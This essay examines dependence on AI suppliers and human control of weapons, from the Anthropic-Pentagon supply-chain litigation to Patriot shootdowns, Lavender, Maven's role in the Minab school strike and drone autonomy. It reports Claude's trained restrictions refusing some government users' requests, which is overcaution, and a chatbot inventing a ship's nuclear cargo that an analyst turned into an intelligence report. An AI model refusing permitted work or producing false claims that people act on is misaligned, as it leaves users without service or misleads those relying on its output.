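The Pentagon's case relied on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do this. Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested new models before they went into use.

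By then the government had largely abandoned its claim of backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, citing the company's hostility in the press. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and gone beyond what Section 3252 allows. She noted that Hegseth had also considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and that the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor, but not that it could impose these penalties.

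#### The appeals ruling and the dissent

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result under the broader 2018 law. He wrote that the Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one such case, described in the California record, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

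Katsas also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, the contractor behind the Maven targeting system, about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. In the California case, neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

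The majority answered the point that Anthropic had no "kill switch" by saying that the company shapes Claude through the training of each new version. It wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Lin's findings concerned a model the Pentagon already had, while the majority was also considering the models the Pentagon would need later. On this reasoning, a delivered copy of Claude resembled offline software, but the Pentagon still depended on Anthropic for new versions.

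The judges disagreed most sharply over whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

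Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that neighbouring words in the law, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", limited "manipulate" to subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats.

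The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252, so the two rulings on what the laws allow can both stand. Their accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning on free speech, which was that Anthropic had argued for AI safety since its founding and the Pentagon had kept giving it work until it refused a contract term. The majority therefore saw a contract dispute, while Lin saw a government making an example of a critic.

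On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

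### A veto or a safeguard

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues more calmly that commanders cannot be sure what they will be able to do if a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that a mission needs. Unlike a company's executives, commanders answer to an elected government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court's majority similarly held that balancing the risks was up to the President and the Secretary.

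Michael based this reading on a meeting in December 2025. By his account, Anthropic said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its two prohibitions. A commander with minutes to act would then have to wait for a private company's decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

The same limits can also protect human control. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare prevents the Pentagon from using Claude to choose and strike targets without a person making the decision. A developer may also know more than its customer about how its model fails, and Amodei presented the limits as based on that knowledge. Horowitz and Scharre include proper design and testing in meaningful human control, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a designer to be the person who understands the system and answers for it. On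 this view, Anthropic's people were part of the human control of the weapon, and removing their limits would have weakened that control.

A fixed limit that both sides have agreed to leaves the user in control, because a commander who knows what Claude may not do can plan around it. But a supplier that can reinterpret the limit during an operation has real power over the user. Most of the evidence about Anthropic concerns fixed limits, though Michael's account of the phone call and the questions about the operation abroad gave the Pentagon some reason to worry about reinterpretation. Restrictions introduced by training are less predictable than those in a contract. Testing can reveal many of a model's refusals, but it can't provide certainty. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block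 US Supply-Risk Label*.

A supplier's limits are a weak safeguard for everyone else. Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon respected its limits. A supplier can also abandon its own limits, as Anthropic had done with several. And the customer can switch to a rival. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the break. A law would bind all suppliers, and a legislature would decide the limits.

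The dispute also shows a customer's power over its supplier. Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, describing the possible loss as a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company. If Henderson is right about the consequences of the ruling, the government has the kind of discretion over its suppliers that Pettit calls domination, since other companies may give in before anyone threatens them. The courts can still check that discretion, as Lin did, but the majority's reading leaves them less room to do so.

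### Competition, contracts and open models

Competition makes it easier to leave a supplier, which by Emerson's rule reduces the supplier's power. Competition is also the best reason to doubt that Anthropic could have held the Pentagon hostage, since Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. Even so, the Pentagon allowed itself about six months to remove Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. A hospital usually cannot make a vendor it has dismissed keep supplying it. Competition also offers little protection when one government can give the same order to every supplier, or when no comparable rival exists, as with the Starlink satellite network that Ukraine's forces have used.

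A contract can limit a supplier's discretion by fixing the price, guaranteeing notice or keeping a particular version available. This works well for problems that develop slowly but is less useful in an emergency, because money a court may award later does not get the hospital's scans read on time. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case even after expediting it. Small customers often have to accept standard terms, and no contract with a supplier binds the state that regulates the supplier, as users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 discovered.

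Open-weight models are the most direct protection against a supplier withdrawing its model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and run it. No supplier can then switch off or change that copy. The user still needs chips and electricity, and the model keeps the behaviour its developer trained into it unless someone with the skill retrains it.

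A saved copy of a model, like offline software, stays securely under the user's control but may become less useful as it ages. For some work this hardly matters, since a model that reads scans will read the same kinds of scan as well as it did a year ago. But if an army's opponent has newer models, the army's own copy may stop being good enough within months, and it will then need a supplier again.

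## Human control in air defence and targeting

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have supervised weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. Their record and the newer software that recommends targets to people both provide tests of the argument from dependence outside the laboratory.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) names three American weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage a target without a person firing each shot: the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot missiles. Israel's Lavender and the Pentagon's Maven are decision-support systems, which help people find and choose targets. The UN talks and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 deal mainly with weapons that can select and engage targets themselves.

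An officer who must approve each target recommended by a decision-support system may have less control than a captain who switches a Phalanx gun to automatic, even though the officer has the stronger formal role. The captain has made a judgement about a narrow class of targets, fast objects heading for the ship, and that judgement will probably still hold when the gun fires. The officer who approves one name from a list of thousands may know nothing about that person except a score. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes two effects of decision-support systems, on how people respond to recommendations and on the scale and speed of attack. Greater speed can leave too little time for judgement even if nobody trusts the software too much.

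### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air and passes the data to a control station. The software or an operator identifies each object from its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to a coded radio query known as IFF ("identification friend or foe"). In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the software fires unless an operator stops it. The manufacturer, Raytheon, describes this as automation with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

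During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004, which gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado did not answer the IFF query, probably because its equipment had lost power.
2. As the aircraft descended, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit a landing jet.
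3. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, and had no wider picture of the air traffic around them.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They believed the missile was coming for them, and fired.

The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise a false alarm. If they had waited, the software would probably have dropped the classification as the Tornado's path changed.

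The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. Paul Scharre describes the case in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The Patriot system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. The officer gave no order to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Patriot crew approved the attack on the Tornado, but by Scharre's account nobody decided to attack the F/A-18. The crew's approval added very little protection because they had only the software's classification to go on and almost no time to question it. Breaking Defense reports that John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system".

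Kahn and colleagues blame the Army's policies for much of this. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to act against a ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged trust. The Army thus taught operators a form of automation bias, toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may not have been biased under Jovchevski and colleagues' stricter definition, since they had little chance of finding evidence against the classification within a minute.

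Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the main fault lay in Patriot's development, when Army users and software contractors had too little contact, and that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. The overly broad criteria for identifying missiles support his argument. But the British inquiry also named training and firing doctrine as contributory factors, and a crew that had practised on false alarms might have held its fire.

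The Army had also prepared for a different kind of war. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false. An operator may therefore be wrong to trust an alarm even when the software classifies 99.99% of friendly aircraft correctly. The same settings would make more sense under a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft flying.

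### Aegis and the airliner

Aegis, which protects warships, has much the same functions as Patriot, including a mode that fires automatically unless someone halts it, but the Navy uses it differently. Kahn and colleagues report that several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But it also says that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", a rule that would not have protected the Tornado.

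In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. The Navy's investigation found that the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

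*What is Human in Judgment?* presents the *Vincennes* as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which is closer to the "looking but not seeing" of Manzey's experiments. Critics of the design also note that the console showed altitude as a plain number, so someone had to compare successive readings to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Under either interpretation, the crew's larger role in the decision gave them more opportunity to make a mistake.

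The two services' records are not enough to determine which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart in very different conditions, and nobody has published how often crews of either system corrected the software's mistakes.

### Bode and Watts on hollow control

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 28 air-defence systems and several well-known shootdowns, including those by Patriot and the *Vincennes*. They argue that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal role in specific targeting decisions. Operators often do not understand how the system reaches its classifications, lack situation awareness, and have too little time to deliberate. Armed forces came to treat this arrangement as normal without any treaty approving it, and Bode and Watts fear that it has set the standard for acceptable human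 control of newer weapons.

The Tornado case fits their description closely, since the crew had all three problems. Their evidence is weaker on how typical such cases are, because investigators write long reports about shootdowns but rarely report on crews that correctly held fire. Military practice also doesn't prove that governments have accepted a legal or moral norm, although it makes a stricter norm harder to negotiate.

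Bode and Watts's charge that human control is meaningless is convincing when a system defends a busy air corridor, but not when it defends an empty sector against ballistic missiles. No human can aim by hand at a ballistic missile, and a commander who knows that no aircraft are in the sector can make a sound judgement before switching to automatic. In a busy corridor, a judgement made an hour earlier may be out of date, and the remaining control depends on an operator who is badly placed to exercise it.

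Evidence from air defence only partly supports the claim that relying on automation destroys skill. The Army had never trained the Patriot crews of 2003 to recognise false alarms, and they depended on the software from the start, like a junior doctor who has never read a scan unaided. The accounts give no sign that the crews once had this skill and lost it.

### Taking advice about aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a simplified version of the Patriot operator's task on 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used a guide to features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

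After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten test rounds. They had ten or seven seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. After answering, they received a recommendation in most rounds, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in training, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random. Participants could then keep their first answer or switch.

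Horowitz and Kahn also scored people's background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. With other characteristics held at their averages, people with the lowest scores switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with moderate scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They suggest that complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and well-informed people come closer to the right level of trust.

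A low rate of switching is not necessarily good, because these figures combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, or 53%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Only 25 of the 9,000 reached the top of the scale by answering both questions about AI correctly.

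Advice from a human had similar effects. People switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the adviser was extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in training. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Skill at the task therefore seems to make people less dependent on the AI, as the argument from dependence predicts.

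*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against the guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, but they were still less likely to follow wrong advice after the researchers adjusted for this. They also switched answers more often when the adviser was extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%).

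The researchers think West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not randomly assign anyone to it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest such training could work, but cautioned that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a detailed replica of a military targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the study found strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm rather than automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

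These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers will approve whatever a screen proposes. But the participants had no queue of a hundred further targets and no commander demanding more. In laboratory studies, people became complacent when they had other work to do, and neither of these experiments recreated that condition.

### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military system that gives Palestinians in Gaza a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The NZ Herald describes a formal process in which an intelligence analyst vets the recommendations of Israel's targeting software and a senior officer adds the approved ones to a bank of targets. The legal journal *JUSTICE* states the principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

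In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* published a different account, based on six anonymous intelligence officers. It reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists, after a manual check of several hundred names had found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) says the report describes personnel who often served as a "rubber stamp".

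One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each. If a tenth of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people on the list would not be militants, and checking each person's sex would identify very few of them.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. *What is Human in Judgment?* also says that early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", citing later Washington Post reporting. It attributes the results to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

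The two accounts disagree about what the reviewers did, but both suggest that policy shaped it, not just misplaced trust in a computer. According to *+972*, commanders knew the error rate and still authorised officers to rely on the list. In the other account, commanders chose how certain the identification had to be. Reviewers may well have become complacent too, but an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name because superiors consider that enough is mainly carrying out their decision.

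Lavender may also have changed which people the army attacked. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* suggests that foot soldiers, who were easier to locate than senior commanders, quickly dominated the lists. Reviewers who considered one name at a time could not easily correct this imbalance, even if they judged each name well.

### Maven and the school in Minab

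Palantir's Maven system automates more of the targeting process than Lavender does. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on Maven's role in the 2026 war. He said it combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and generated attack plans. A person still had to approve the result.

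On 28 February, the first day of the war, missiles struck a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. AP (2026) noted in July that the number of munitions and a complete list of the dead were still unknown. Bloomberg reported in September that more than 150 people had died, at least 123 of them children. A preliminary American inquiry had found the United States at fault by March, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. But President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." Most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon had not released its report when Bloomberg published its investigation.

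Outdated data is the best-supported cause of the school strike. The site had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as one. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the neighbouring base. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

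*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings, which also point to time pressure and policy failures. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and staff had far less time to finalise each target than in earlier wars. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. The team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody responsible for civilian harm reviewed the Minab site.

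The evidence for automation bias is more disputed. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. Relying on a warning that never comes is a typical error of omission. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". That would not be a case of trusting the machine too much. Both accounts could be true if the platform marked records as old without detecting that this one was wrong, but the published evidence is not enough to tell.

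Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. Officials in the preliminary inquiry had thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Accounts differ on the role of Anthropic's model Claude, which ran inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the Oman Observer says it helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

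Even if Maven made no mistake of its own, it made the pace of the campaign possible. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. A headquarters with so few people could not check 1,000 targets by hand in a day, however skilled they were. The organisation therefore depends on Maven, and a commander can end that dependence only by attacking fewer targets or employing more staff.

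### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

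CNN's four sources traced the error to an analyst at Special Operations Command who had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

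Officials discovered the mistake when they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. It is not publicly known why they did so. They had time to check because ships move slowly and boardings take preparation, and they could still read the original material. A missile crew with one minute would have had neither the time nor the original material.

Keating calls the episode an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst, who apparently accepted an answer that the available intelligence did not support. There is no clear evidence that the analyst was short of time. Automation bias is a less convincing explanation for the officers who received the report. They saw a document in a familiar format and may not have known that AI had produced its central claim, so they were trusting a colleague and an institution. The lack of a single military standard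 for verifying AI-generated information contributed to this.

### Mistakes without such aids

Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" who did not question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source of the data. Her comparison is relevant to judging targeting aids, because people would still make errors without the software.

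In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, visually misidentified them as Iraqi aircraft, and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. As with the Tornado nine years later, the IFF equipment had not identified the helicopters as friendly.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a mistake he made while leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks that AI which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision in close combat, where soldiers have to infer intent from confusing scenes, but accepts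 that autonomous weapons may work in simpler environments such as the open ocean or structured airspace. The Patriot shootdowns suggest caution even in airspace, which is a simple environment only if the software correctly identifies friendly aircraft.

These cases show that human decisions can be wrong, and an aid that reduced such mistakes could save many lives. No public data from Gaza or Iran allow a fair comparison of people's error rates with and without the aid, on the same targets and at the same pace. Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put Maven's accuracy at recognising objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, but they are now old and do not measure how well a person and Maven perform together. An aid could also lower the error rate per target while increasing the total number of mistakes. If software halves the error rate but lets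 an army attack ten times as many targets, wrongful attacks increase fivefold.

Doctrine and training can preserve some human judgement. The Navy keeps several people working on identification, and the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. After 2003, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to be more involved and have more control, which made sense in a war with thousands of friendly sorties for every enemy missile. Such measures require that people have time to use their judgement, and in Gaza and Iran, commanders were using software partly to save that time.

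It is also easier to tell who is responsible when one person makes the decision. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Almost seven months after Minab, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility, and Palantir had said that the data were not its concern. The officials who spoke to reporters were blaming old records, staff cuts, haste and misplaced faith in Maven.

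## Drones, from remote piloting to autonomy

A drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody on board. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both sides in Ukraine have used drones that a pilot steers until impact, and each has reportedly used a few that chose their own targets. The stages between these differ in what a person decides, and in how late that person can still change the decision:

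| Stage | What a person decides | Last chance to change it |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot flies one drone | Route, target and moment of attack | Just before impact, if the link holds |
| The drone guides itself at the end | Route and target | When it locks on, or later if the link still works |
| One operator supervises many drones | Objectives, and perhaps approval of each attack | When the operator next attends to that drone |
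| The drone searches an area for targets | Area, time and type of target | Launch, if there is no link |

In the first stage, the pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show its camera feed, and can steer the drone away at the last second if a child runs into view. But close control does not guarantee good judgement. In August 2021 an American drone crew and its commanders watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours, mistook an aid worker for a bomber, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) adds that drone pilots suffer fatigue, distress and mental overload, which slow their reactions and cause errors.

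In the second stage, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone into it. Ukrainian troops were already using such software for the last few hundred metres in autumn 2025, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the think tank CSIS, reports that by about the end of 2024 the range of target recognition had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat and two in good conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds but needs 72 seconds for two kilometres. If the pilot locks on from two kilometres and then loses the link, the judgement that the target is the right one must still hold more than a minute later.

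At long range the pilot may not be able to identify the target. Martyshchenko, in a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, quotes an admirer of the technology as saying that the pilot may not even see the target, but the AI detects it from a kilometre away and marks it with a square. A pilot who approves the marked target is at Sharkey's third level of control, where software selects a target and a human approves it.

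### Jamming

A piloted drone needs one radio signal to carry commands out and another to carry video back. A jammer overpowers them with noise on the same frequencies. The link is often weakest just before impact, because the drone has dropped low behind hills or buildings and may be close to the target's own jammer. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, called standard FPV drones "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

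According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. The figures come from a study based on interviews with officers and manufacturers, and manufacturers benefit from reporting high success rates. Ukrainian forces also expected a hit only within a "reasonable radius", not on an exact point. Even a much smaller gain would be a good reason to let a drone finish an attack that a pilot has chosen.

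Jamming is a weaker reason to let the drone choose its target. If the signal is lost in the last few hundred metres, software can keep the drone on the target the pilot chose. Sass, in *The age of robotic warfare has arrived*, describes another solution, an FPV drone that trails an optical cable. Nobody can jam its signal, and it can strike up to 30 km from the front line with a pilot in charge throughout. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, but it gives armies a way to counter jamming without letting drones choose their targets. The pressure to let them choose is greater on long flights, if the target moves and the drone can keep neither a cable nor a radio link.

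### How many drones one person can supervise

The other pressure toward autonomy is a shortage of soldiers. Ukraine has fewer than Russia, and CSIS reports that the Ukrainian military's central aim is to take them out of direct combat. Autonomous features also shorten training to between 30 minutes and a day. That lets many more soldiers use drones, but those who learn only the automatic mode depend on it from the start and cannot take over manually when it fails. Drone schools have responded by teaching both automatic and manual modes.

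An army saves more people if each operator can handle several drones. In the early 2000s researchers in human-robot interaction, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, developed an estimate of how many, known as *fan-out*:

drones per operator ≈ (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If each check takes 20 seconds and a drone can then fly alone for 60, the operator can handle 60/20 + 1 = 4 drones, and each gets a quarter of the operator's time. The added 1 is the drone the operator is checking. If better software lets a drone fly alone for 380 seconds, the operator can handle 380/20 + 1 = 20 drones, and each gets 5% of the operator's time.

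Suppose one of these drones picks a wrong target and the operator has ten seconds to stop it. If the operator checks the drones in a fixed rotation, the chance of looking at the right one during those ten seconds is 30/80, or 37.5%, with four drones. With 20 drones it is 30/400, or 7.5%. An alarm could direct the operator's attention, but only if the software detects a problem, and it will not detect one when it has misidentified a bus with high confidence. The formula gives the number of drones an operator can keep flying, which may be far more than the number whose mistakes the operator can prevent.

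The estimate is optimistic even as a measure of workload, because it assumes that drones need attention one at a time and that the operator always notices when one does. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added the time that drones spend waiting for a human to the calculation. This lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67% in the simulation. The main cause of delay was lost situation awareness, meaning here that operators did not realise a drone needed them.

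In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and on situation awareness. The researchers suggested that performance drops once operators are busy more than about 70% of the time. The fan-out estimate assumes they are busy all the time. A 70% limit would reduce the 20 drones in the example to 14, and the four to two.

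People can direct larger groups of drones if they do not have to manage each one separately. Harter and Whittell describe an American exercise at Fort Benning in which one person with a laptop gave a swarm its objectives, and the drones manoeuvred and attacked without further direction. Adams, Hamell and Walker later studied commanders of swarms of more than 100 real robots and found that they were overloaded only for short periods. This is good evidence that commanders can cope with the workload, but the workload can be manageable precisely because the commander is no longer consulted about individual targets.

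Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukrainian developers plan a battery of 64 interceptor drones in which humans are "required only at the last step". If one person had to approve all 64 interceptions at five seconds each, the last approval would come after five minutes and 20 seconds. In that time, an attacking drone at 180 km/h would fly 16 km. The operator would have to approve several interceptions at once, or the army would need more operators. Group approval may be acceptable here because the targets are drones and few civilians are in the air during a drone attack, but it would be much harder to defend if the targets were people.

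### Autonomous attacks that have killed people

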